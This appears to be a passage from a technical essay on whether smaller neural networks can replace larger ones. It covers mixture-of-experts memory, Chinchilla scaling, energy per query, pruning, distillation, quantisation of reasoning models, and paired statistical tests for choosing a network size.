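A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Instead of one large block of weights, a layer has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts must still be in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

OLMoE, the 6.9-billion-parameter model that filled the Jetson's memory, is of this type and has 1.3 billion active parameters. Its memory use depended on its total parameter count. In tests by Alfarizy and colleagues, it was faster than Gemma-2-2B on both machines, although it has more than three times as many parameters. These results do not support their conclusion that the resources needed to run a model on such hardware also depend on the total. Counting only the active share of OLMoE's file, about 0.8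 GB, its speed times size is 91 GB a second on the laptop, in line with the dense models, and 18 GB a second on the Jetson, about 30 per cent below them. On the Jetson it also used 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama-3.2-1B, which has a similar number of active parameters. Using only some of the parameters for each token therefore gave nearly the full saving on the laptop but only part of it on the Jetson.

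On data-centre accelerators, the saving depends on how busy the machine is. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* that mixture-of-experts models use more fixed energy when few requests arrive at once, and that batching substantially narrows the gap in energy per token between them and dense models.

Total and active parameter counts can rank models differently. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models that Yang and Armour tested, has 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. At 8 bits it takes 122 GB to store but reads only about 10 GB per token. A dense model with 30 billion parameters takes 30 GB to store and reads all of it for every token. The dense model therefore needs less memory but more computation per token.

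### Chinchilla and Gopher

With a fixed amount of training computation, a model with twice the parameters can train on only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. With ten times the computation, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). Practitioners condensed this into a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

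To test the finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of computation as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, and it needed a quarter of the memory. There were only two training runs of this size, but the smaller models gave similar results.

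Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β.

E is the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. The table applies the fitted values (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) to the two models and to a hypothetical third.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Sum |
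|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Gopher's size, Chinchilla's text | 280 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.215 |

Gopher did worse because it was trained on too little text for its size. Overfitting played no part, so the result does not support the second razor. The models were trained on each piece of text at most once, so the training loss was as good an estimate of the loss on new text as a separate test. In the formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss if the amount of text stays the same, as the third row shows. A smaller model does better only when the total training compute is fixed, because each added parameter increases the compute needed for every training token.

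### Training small models for longer

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes per token. A model of any size has therefore used as much compute in running as in training once it has handled three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, that is 6 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 billion a day would reach in two months.

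*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) minimises the total computation for training and use. In one example, a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. It saves 2 × 6 billion × 2 trillion = 2.4 × 10^22 operations in use. The net saving is 1.7 × 10^22, or 17 per cent of the total, so the extra training must take about 0.7 × 10^22 operations, which the developer recovers after about 600 billion tokens. If the expected use is 10 trillion tokens, a model with 13.6 billion parameters can replace one with 30 billion by training on 2.84 times as much text, and total computation falls by 28 per cent.

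These savings are estimates from the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to models trained on at most about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the loss kept falling across this range, but more slowly than such a formula predicts. The real savings are therefore probably somewhat smaller.

Developers have gone far in this direction. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, according to *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025). That is 889 tokens per parameter, or 44 times the rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the rule of thumb as deliberately overtrained to make them cheap to run.

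The case for small models is stronger when users ask for several attempts at each answer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave models the same training budget and the same running budget, so smaller models could make more attempts. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts, while a model with 455 million parameters, trained at the usual ratio, could make about two. When asked to guess the last word of a passage, the small model was right at least once 49.9 per cent of the time and the large one 27.3 per cent. This scoring assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the attempts. Every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters.

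The balance between training and running costs varies by company. Yang and Armour cite a 2022 report that running models took about three fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025, and about $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. A laboratory that keeps replacing its models may spend more on making them than on running them. A small model trained for longer therefore makes the most sense when people will use it heavily for a long time.

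### Energy per query

The best figure for energy use in a real service comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory of their host machines 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling 0.02 Wh each. The total excludes training. Energy use per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly through changes to the models, including mixture-of-experts designs and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

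Two other figures are close. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining the method. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimated 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters, and found that ignoring batching makes estimates 4 to 20 times too high. However, a typical query is a poor guide to total energy use. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10 per cent of requests took about 60 per cent of the energy. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts people type would understate the present total by a factor of about 3.4.

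These figures don't show how much of the energy use is due to a model's size. Yang and Armour measured the accelerators' energy use while the models worked through seven standard tests. Energy use correlated more strongly with the number of tokens a model wrote (rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with its number of active parameters (0.28 to 0.52). Many of the models can reason at length before answering, and turning this on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 without changing the weights.

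Model size still affects the energy used per token. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a home graphics card, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used 98.6 joules per prompt, while a reasoning model with 4 billion used 3,590, or 36 times as much. The paper attributes the gap to the long reasoning, but the larger model wrote only 3.8 times as many tokens (about 1,970 against 515) and used about 9.5 times as much energy for each. That is close to the eightfold difference in parameters, although the two models also differ in other ways.

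### Computation as a measure of simplicity

In *The Big Data razor*, Ezequiel López-Rubio proposes defining simplicity by the amount of computation required, and rewrites Ockham's rule as "Computations should not be multiplied beyond necessity." Older measures, such as parameter counts, VC dimension and description length, leave out the computation needed to fit a model, which determines which methods are practical on large data sets. Suppose one training method's running time grows in proportion to the number of examples and another's in proportion to its square, and both take the same time on 1,000 examples. On a billion examples, the second takes a million times as long as the first, which makes it impractical however few parameters its models have.

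On this view, people count parameters because the count roughly indicates how much computation a model needs. López-Rubio also ties the idea to energy, arguing that the most accurate model is not always worth running. For instance, a web shop may earn less from better predictions of its customers' behaviour than it spends on the extra computation.

Defining simplicity by computational demands gives the first razor a reason that applies to neural networks, whereas Domingos's appeal to comprehensibility hardly applies to them. But simplicity then becomes a property of the whole system, including the hardware, as López-Rubio accepts, so a network becomes simpler when it runs on a better chip. MacKay had kept simplicity and computation separate by leaving computation to decision theory, and it is not clear what is gained by calling a network simple instead of saying that it needs little computation.

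The parameter count can also be a poor guide to the amount of computation. A convolutional filter of 3 by 3 pixels has 9 weights, and applying it at all 1,024 positions of a 32 by 32 image takes 9,216 multiplications. A fully connected unit applied to the same image has 1,024 weights and performs 1,024 multiplications, so the filter needs nine times as many multiplications with about a hundredth of the parameters.

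### When extra size is worth its cost

Yang and Armour compared 82 combinations of a model and a setting (reasoning on or off), and for 61 of them another combination scored at least as well with less energy. The median excess was between 2.6 and 4.8 times, depending on the hardware. In one case, a dense model with 30 billion parameters and reasoning switched on scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as a mixture-of-experts model without reasoning that scored 79.5. When two options are equally accurate, there is no reason to choose the one that uses more energy, and this is the situation the first razor describes. But since energy use follows active parameters only loosely, a designer who wants to minimise it should measure it rather than rely on the model's size.

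Choosing among the other 21 is harder because a higher score takes more energy. On every class of hardware, the best score came from a model with reasoning switched on, and a model without it came within five points using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Most people would probably pay for those five points if an error wasted their time. If a prompt uses 0.24 Wh on one model and five times as much on another, the extra electricity costs about 0.02 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the second model prevents five wrong answers in a hundred, each error avoided costs about 0.4 cents, while a minute of an employee's time costs 50 cents at $30 an hour.

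The annual totals for a single user or institution are also modest. Garland and Heneghan estimate that AI use at a university with 20,000 students takes about 17 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $3,500 at the same price, or 17 cents per student. Their high-use scenario for 2030 is about 17 times higher, or nearly $3 per student. On these figures, a university would rarely accept a less accurate model just to save on electricity. But accelerators also cost money, and a provider that serves billions of prompts pays the extra cost of a larger model on every one.

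A larger network can also reach a lower loss when trained on the same text. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model of Gopher's size trained on Chinchilla's text would have had a lower loss than Chinchilla, but would have needed four times the computation in training and in every later use. Whether that model is over-large depends on whether the lower loss is worth the extra computation.

When memory or time has a fixed limit, financial cost alone can't determine which network to use. The large digit network takes up 3.2 MB and needs about 1.6 million operations per image. These demands are negligible on a laptop, so even a slight gain in accuracy would justify using it there. It does not fit on the 512 kB controller chip unless it is first made smaller.

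## Can a smaller network match a larger one?

A designer who needs a digit network for the 512 kB controller chip can train a small one from the start, or train the large one and shrink it afterwards. Shrinking it allows the network to be larger during training than in use. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, compared this to insects, which have one body for feeding as larvae and a different one for travelling and reproducing as adults.

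### Training directly, or pruning

The direct way to get a small network is to fix a small architecture, initialise its parameters randomly and train it as usual. This avoids training a larger network, but the designer must choose the network's size before knowing how large it needs to be for the task.

Pruning starts from a large trained network and removes weights. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Pool and colleagues trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold size, and retrained the remaining weights from their existing values. Repeating the deletion and retraining let them remove more. They cut the image network AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without losing accuracy on ImageNet. A digit-recognition network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units kept 22,000 of its 267,000 parameters, and its error fell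 from 1.64 to 1.59 per cent.

Retraining made most of this possible. It let AlexNet keep its accuracy until about a tenth of the weights remained, compared with about a third without retraining. The retraining took 173 hours, and the original training took 75.

Removing nine tenths of the weights makes the file less than ten times smaller, because the file must also record where each remaining weight belongs. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights, which take 4 MB at 4 bytes each. After pruning to 10 per cent, the remaining 100,000 weights take 0.4 MB. A 2-byte column number for each weight adds 0.2 MB, and a list of where each row starts adds 4 kB. The total is about 0.6 MB, which is 6.6 times smaller than the original.

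*Deep Compression* (2015) shortens the position list by storing each surviving weight's distance from the previous one, in 5 bits for fully connected layers. If the surviving weights are scattered at random, the layer then takes about 0.48 MB, a little under an eighth of its unpruned size. The position list takes up a larger share of the storage when each weight is stored in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the full layer takes 0.5 MB and the pruned one, with 2-byte column numbers, takes 0.25 MB, half as much. The large digit network, pruned to 10 per cent at 32 bits, takes about 485 kB and just fits on the controller chip. The small network has about as many non-zero weights but takes 318 kB, because it needs no position list.

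The pruned network may not run faster, either. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, removed half the individual weights of a language model and measured no gain in training speed on Google's TPU v4 chips, which have no circuits for skipping zeros. Some Nvidia chips run faster if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but not if the zeros are scattered. Structured pruning avoids the problem by deleting whole units, channels or layers, which leaves a smaller network without gaps. Deleting 900 of the large digit network's 1,000 hidden units, for example, gives it the small network's shape. Training ran 1.9 times as fast when Xu and colleagues halved the model by removing layers, and 1.4 times as fast when they narrowed the layers instead.

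### Distillation

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large trained network (the teacher) gives to every class. Suppose that for an image of a handwritten 2, the teacher outputs 10 for the class 2, 4 for the class 3 and 1 for the class 7, leaving out the other classes. Softmax, the usual way to convert outputs to probabilities, raises e to the power of each output and divides by the total, which gives 0.9974, 0.0025 and 0.0001. These probabilities show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, information that the label doesn't contain. But the last two are so small that they hardly affect the student's training.

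Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all outputs by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion. With T = 5 the probabilities are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. The student's loss on one image is

loss = λ × T² × (−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (−ln r),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class i at temperature T, and the sum runs over all classes. The probability r is the one the student gives to the correct class at temperature 1, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first part is smallest when the student matches the teacher. The factor T² is there because the slopes of that part shrink in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's probabilities.

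In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a teacher network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images. A student with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone and 74 when trained to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20. The student has a little over half the teacher's parameters, so the saving in size was modest. The student trained on labels alone also lacked the teacher's regularisation, so other methods of preventing overfitting might have closed part of the gap between 146 and 74 errors.

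In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they raised the bias for that class, the student still classified 98.6 per cent of the test 3s correctly. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits.

### Quantisation and growth

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. With 4 bits, a weight can take 16 values, so if a group of weights runs from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 2/15 ≈ 0.133 apart. A weight of 0.30 lies 9.75 steps above −1, so the program rounds it to step 10 and stores that number. The network then uses −1 + 10 × 2/15 ≈ 0.333 instead of 0.30. With 8 bits the weight would become 0.302, and with 3 bits 0.429. The program stores the range once for the whole group and needs no list of weight positions.

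Growth instead starts with a small network. The designer trains it, adds units or layers, continues training, and stops once the error on held-back images no longer falls. The designer can add a unit without changing the network's outputs by copying a hidden unit with all its weights, then halving the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. Adding a little random noise then lets the two units develop differently. Growth doesn't require training a network much larger than the final one, but somebody has to decide when and where to add units.

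A related method keeps the number of weights fixed but moves them during training, dropping weak connections and adding new ones elsewhere. According to Xu and colleagues, Evci and colleagues found in 2020 that a sparse network with fixed connections can get stuck at a poor solution, and that letting the connections change helps it escape.

### Lottery tickets

Training only a tenth of a network's weights would save computation if they were good enough, but engineers who retrained pruned networks from new random weights usually got worse results. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suggested that the starting values were the reason. They hypothesised that a large random network contains a much smaller one that can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone from its original starting values. They called such a subnetwork a winning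 ticket.

To find a smaller network that could match a larger one, Frankle and Carbin saved the random starting values, trained the network, deleted the smallest 20 per cent of the weights in each layer, and reset the remaining weights to their saved values. They then repeated the procedure on the smaller network. On MNIST, a network with 266,000 weights learned fastest when 21 per cent of them remained, reaching its lowest validation loss in 38 per cent fewer steps than the full network. With 13.5 per cent left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and with 3.6 per cent left it was about the same. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, accuracy fell below the full network's with 21 per cent of the weights left, compared with 2.9 per cent when they used the original values.

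In "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis", Frankle and Carbin found that accuracy rose and then fell as they pruned, a curve they called an Occam's hill, citing Rasmussen and Ghahramani. Finding a winning ticket (a small subnetwork that can match the full network when trained alone) takes a lot of computation. Each round of training and pruning removes 20 per cent of the remaining weights, so reaching a ticket with 21 per cent of the original weights takes seven rounds. They tested only small image collections, and in deeper networks they found tickets only if they lowered the learning rate (the size of the training steps) or raised it gradually at the start.

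Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, disputed the need to train the large network first. They trained pruned architectures from new random weights, using no more computation than the large network had needed. When pruning had removed whole channels, the retrained networks usually did at least as well as those that kept their inherited weights. A narrowed ResNet-34 reached 73.0 per cent on ImageNet from a random start and 72.6 per cent from inherited weights. When pruning had removed 60 per cent of the individual weights of a ResNet-50, inherited weights did better, reaching 76.1 per cent against 74.9 from a random start.

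At the usual learning rate, winning tickets also had no advantage over random initialisation on CIFAR-10. They had one at a learning rate ten times lower, but all the networks were less accurate at that rate. Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding a good architecture. In one image network, pruning kept all 128 channels in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh.

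Frankle and Carbin confirmed that one of these networks could lose up to 80 per cent of its weights and still train well from a random start. But they also found winning tickets after removing as much as 98.5 per cent of the weights, and random restarts did much worse at that level of pruning. The two sets of results are compatible if the starting values matter only in very sparse networks.

### Train large, then compress

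Li, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2020) studied how large a network should be during training if its final size is fixed. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, they trained versions of the language model RoBERTa with 3 to 24 layers, each for about eleven and a half days. They then adapted the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compressed them by quantisation and pruning.

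Li and colleagues found that, for almost every memory budget, the most accurate model was a large one that had been heavily compressed. The layers of a 24-layer model at 4 bits per weight take as much memory as those of a 3-layer model at 32 bits, so one budget could fit very different models. Rounding weights to 4 bits reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. This was still true after longer training, so the large models were not easier to compress merely because their training was less complete. They measured memory but not speed.

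Wilson claims that larger networks can be compressed into smaller files. Li and colleagues found that, at certain levels of accuracy, larger original models needed fewer non-zero weights after pruning. This supports a weaker claim than Wilson's, because the number of non-zero weights fell only through deliberate pruning and retraining for one task. The advantage of size also depended on plentiful data. When they used only 1 per cent of their 3.4 billion words of training text, the largest models overfitted and did worse than smaller ones.

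### Pruned language models in 2026

Xu and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison with a language model. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture, which has 8 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained the pruned architectures from random weights, once on 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. The unpruned model scored 68.6 per cent.

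| What the pruning removed | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Part of each layer (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Part of each layer (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

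With equal training after pruning, the pruned model always outperformed the model trained from a random start. The long run from a random start overtook both Minitron methods but stayed about a point behind the other three. That one-point lead is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run. When Xu and colleagues removed 81 per cent of the parameters by deleting layers, the pruned model had no advantage even over the short run from a random start.

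Training on the same number of tokens can take different amounts of computation. At six operations per parameter per token, training the large model, pruning it to a smaller dense one and retraining takes about 1.1 × 10^22 operations, while the long run on the small architecture takes 0.7 × 10^22. But if someone has already published the trained large model, only the retraining remains, which takes a fifth as much computation as the long run. Pruning therefore makes more sense for people who can download a good large model than for those who would have to train one.

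In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team cut a mixture-of-experts model from 80 billion parameters (3 billion active) to 23 billion (2 billion active). The original averaged 82.7 on eight tests. After 120 billion tokens of training with distillation, the pruned model averaged 73.5, and a network with the same architecture but random initial weights averaged 61.7. Both small networks learned from the same teacher, so the inherited weights account for the 12-point difference. The randomly initialised network might have narrowed the gap with more training, but it was not given a longer run.

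With 400 billion tokens, the pruned model's average rose to 75.0. Tang and colleagues recommend pruning in two stages, but in their results pruning all at once gave practically the same average. The model's score fell least on school mathematics and most on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Original, 80 billion parameters | Pruned and distilled, 23 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.1 | 85.8 |
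| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.2 | 77.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 62.9 | 53.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 85.1 | 70.7 |

Multiple-choice tests can hide much of the damage from removing layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a published Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. It solved 23.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems and 15.3 per cent of a set of programming problems, or 49 and 34 per cent of the original model's scores. The model that Xu and colleagues cut to half its layers kept 94 per cent of its parent's average score on multiple-choice tests. The models and training differ, but removing layers seems to harm a model's ability to write out a solution far more than its ability to pick one from a list.

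### Low-bit reasoning models

Quantisation to 4 bits lowers scores only slightly on most tests, but using fewer bits can lower them severely. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, rounded the weights of models that reason at length before they answer. The table shows two of these models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and two common rounding methods, AWQ and GPTQ. One of the six reasoning tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

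| Model and weights | Six reasoning tests | AIME 2025 | Three general tests | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 bits | 72.5% | 76.7% | 63.7% | |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 73.2% | 80.0% | 63.3% | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits (GPTQ) | 67.1% | 63.3% | 61.0% | +49% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits (AWQ) | 45.7% | 20.0% | 60.3% | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, 16 bits | 74.8% | 86.7% | 73.0% | |
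| Qwen3-30B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 74.1% | 83.3% | 71.7% | +14% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3 bits (GPTQ) | 74.7% | 83.3% | 71.3% | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3 bits (AWQ) | 68.4% | 73.3% | 68.7% | +33% |

The same 3-bit rounding lowered the small model's score by 3 points on general tests and by 57 on the competition. The larger model withstood the rounding better, as the larger RoBERTa models had in 2020. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds, across 76 quantised configurations, that the damage depends on the number of bits, the model's size, the rounding method and the type of task.

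*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the losses to small errors that build up over a long chain of reasoning. For example, suppose rounding adds a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of an error that ruins the answer. An answer of 1,100 tokens, about the length the 4-billion model needed for a school mathematics problem, would then have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such an error. At 21,000 tokens, the model's average on the competition, the chance would fall to 12 per cent. Real models can notice and correct some errors, which may be one reason they write more.

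The extra tokens a 4-bit model writes can cancel its gain in speed. On one set of reasoning tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 at 4 bits, although the 4-bit version can produce tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Lian and colleagues got better results when the model trained with the rounding in place, but this requires further training.

### Is the extra size needed only for the search?

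If a small network works well once found but is hard to train from a random start, a larger network's extra parameters may be needed only to find it. Frankle and Carbin suggested, in what they described as an untested conjecture, that a larger network is more likely to contain a subnetwork with good starting values because it contains more subnetworks. The number of subnetworks grows very fast with network size. For example, there are about 10^140 ways to choose 100 of the large digit network's 1,000 hidden units.

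The student in the MNIST experiment is good evidence for part of this idea. The same architecture made 146 errors after training on labels and 74 after training with a teacher, so it could express the better function, but ordinary training had not found it. The ImageNet networks with individual weights pruned also support this, since they did worse when trained from a random start, even with a comparable amount of computation.

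Longer training can often replace starting from a larger network. In both Liu's and Xu's experiments, when whole channels or layers were removed, training the smaller network for longer usually did as well as pruning. Those small networks had lacked training, and starting from a large network was one way to supply it. The case for extra size during training is therefore strongest when pruning removes individual weights and leaves the rest scattered, but ordinary hardware runs these networks no faster.

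The experiments also don't rule out that the finished network sometimes needs the extra size. Networks that kept half their weights, or stored each weight in 4 bits, had nearly the same average scores on general tests. But the model cut from 80 billion parameters to 23 billion still scored 14 points below the original on difficult reasoning tasks after retraining on 400 billion tokens. Better training might recover some of that loss, but the smaller size might also make it unavoidable.

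A designer who applies the first razor should therefore compare the networks in the form people will use, and count the computation spent on any large parent network as part of training. If the small digit network does worse than the large one after ordinary training, 100 hidden units may still be enough, because longer training or a few hours of distillation might close the gap. The designer should try both before accepting the larger network's extra computation in every later use.

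## When are two networks close enough to choose the smaller?

The first razor applies to two networks with the same error on new data. In practice the condition has to be looser, because two trained networks almost never score exactly the same and a designer can only estimate their errors from a sample. The smaller network may be worse, but by less than an amount the designer chooses, called the tolerance or margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and adds that people must fix it before they see the data. Otherwise a designer could always pick a margin that the small network meets.

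Medical researchers reason in the same way when a milder treatment might do nearly as well as a stronger one. The CAP-IT trial compared lower doses and shorter courses with higher and longer ones, using a margin of 8 percentage points. According to *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), the measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The whole interval lay below 8, so the trial counted as evidence that the milder treatment was "non-inferior".

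A designer can compare network sizes in five steps:

1. Fix the tolerated loss of accuracy before training anything.
2. Train several networks of each size from different random starting values.
3. Run them all on the same held-back images, with the same scoring, and compare them image by image.
4. Choose the cheapest size whose loss is within the tolerance, allowing for sampling error.
5. Confirm the choice on images that played no part in it.

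### How much loss to tolerate

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known level of noise, instead of a round number. Suppose the small digit network saves $20 per million images, and a clerk corrects each misread digit for 1 cent. If its accuracy is 0.2 percentage points lower, it misreads 2,000 more digits per million, and correcting them costs the $20 it saved. Any larger loss of accuracy makes the small network more expensive.

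The starting accuracy matters too. A fall from 95.3 to 95.0 per cent raises the number of mistakes by 6 per cent, while a fall from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent raises it by 75 per cent.

The tolerance for a difference in score between two networks should be no smaller than the measurement noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same language model several times on 25,282 questions, changing at most the software or the hardware. Between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the overall score moved by up to 0.14 points. A tolerance of 0.1 points would therefore be too small, because two runs of the same model can differ by more than that.

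### An example with 10,000 images

Suppose the large digit network scores 95.3 per cent on 10,000 held-back images and the small one scores 95.0. The standard error of a score, which is its typical error from using a limited sample, is about 0.21 points for the large network and 0.22 for the small one. If the networks had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.21² + 0.22²), or 0.30 points. The gap of 0.3 points would then be about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

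Both networks were tested on the same images, and most images are easy for both or hard for both. Comparing their results image by image therefore gives more information than comparing their overall accuracy.

| | Small network right | Small network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large network right | 9,415 | 115 |
| Large network wrong | 85 | 385 |

The 9,800 images on which the networks agree have no bearing on which is better. If the networks were equally accurate, each of the other 200 would be equally likely to favour either one, and the difference between the two counts would typically be about √200 = 14.1. The actual difference is 115 − 85 = 30, so z = 30/14.1 = 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would give the large network a lead at least this big only about 2 per cent of the time. Quinn McNemar published this paired test in 1947.

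Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the scores of a compressed language model and its original as separate samples typically overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. The factor is nearly the same in the digit example. Because questions on which the two models agree are irrelevant to the comparison, they also cut one test nearly in half by dropping questions whose score never changed in ten slightly randomised runs of the original model. The shorter test kept 86 to 89 per cent of the disagreements.

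The large network is therefore probably better, but the designer needs to know by how much. The standard error of the gap is now 0.141 points, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the loss from choosing the small network is 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.141 = 0.53 points. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.5 points, but a designer who had set a tolerance of 0.6 can choose the small network even though it is measurably worse.

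### Finding no difference and showing a small one

If the designer had tested only 1,000 images, with 12 that only the large network got right and 9 that only the small one did, the gap would still be 0.3 points, but z would be 3/√21 = 0.65, which is not significant. This would not show that the networks are equivalent, because almost any two networks show no significant difference on a very small test. The upper limit on the loss would rise to about 1.05 points, so the designer could not rule out a loss of a whole point.

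A failure to meet the tolerance needs the same care. The result on 10,000 images does not show that the small network loses more than 0.5 points, only that the data cannot rule it out. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the designer needs about

images = 6.18 × disagreement rate / (tolerance − true loss)²,

where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². With disagreement on 2 per cent of images and a tolerance of 0.5 points, that is about 4,900 images if the networks are equally accurate, but about 31,000 if the small one really loses 0.3 points.

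In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) applied this kind of formula to 1,707 published comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. At the median disagreement rate of 12 per cent, a tolerance of 2 points requires 1,855 questions, or 7,722 if the scores are treated as separate samples. Halving the tolerance to 1 point quadruples the requirement. These counts are somewhat low for Singh's purpose, which was to rule out gains as well as losses above 2 points. They give that two-sided check a chance of success closer to 60 per cent than 80.

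Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a numerical tolerance stated in advance, or with the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to repeat the comparison. Despite these gaps in reporting, 10 of the 11 evaluations that Singh could assess were large enough for a tolerance of 2 points.

### Random starts and a final check

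The paired test compares two particular networks, which is enough if the designer already has both and only wants to know which to use. To compare the two sizes, the designer needs several networks of each, because different starting values might have reversed the result.

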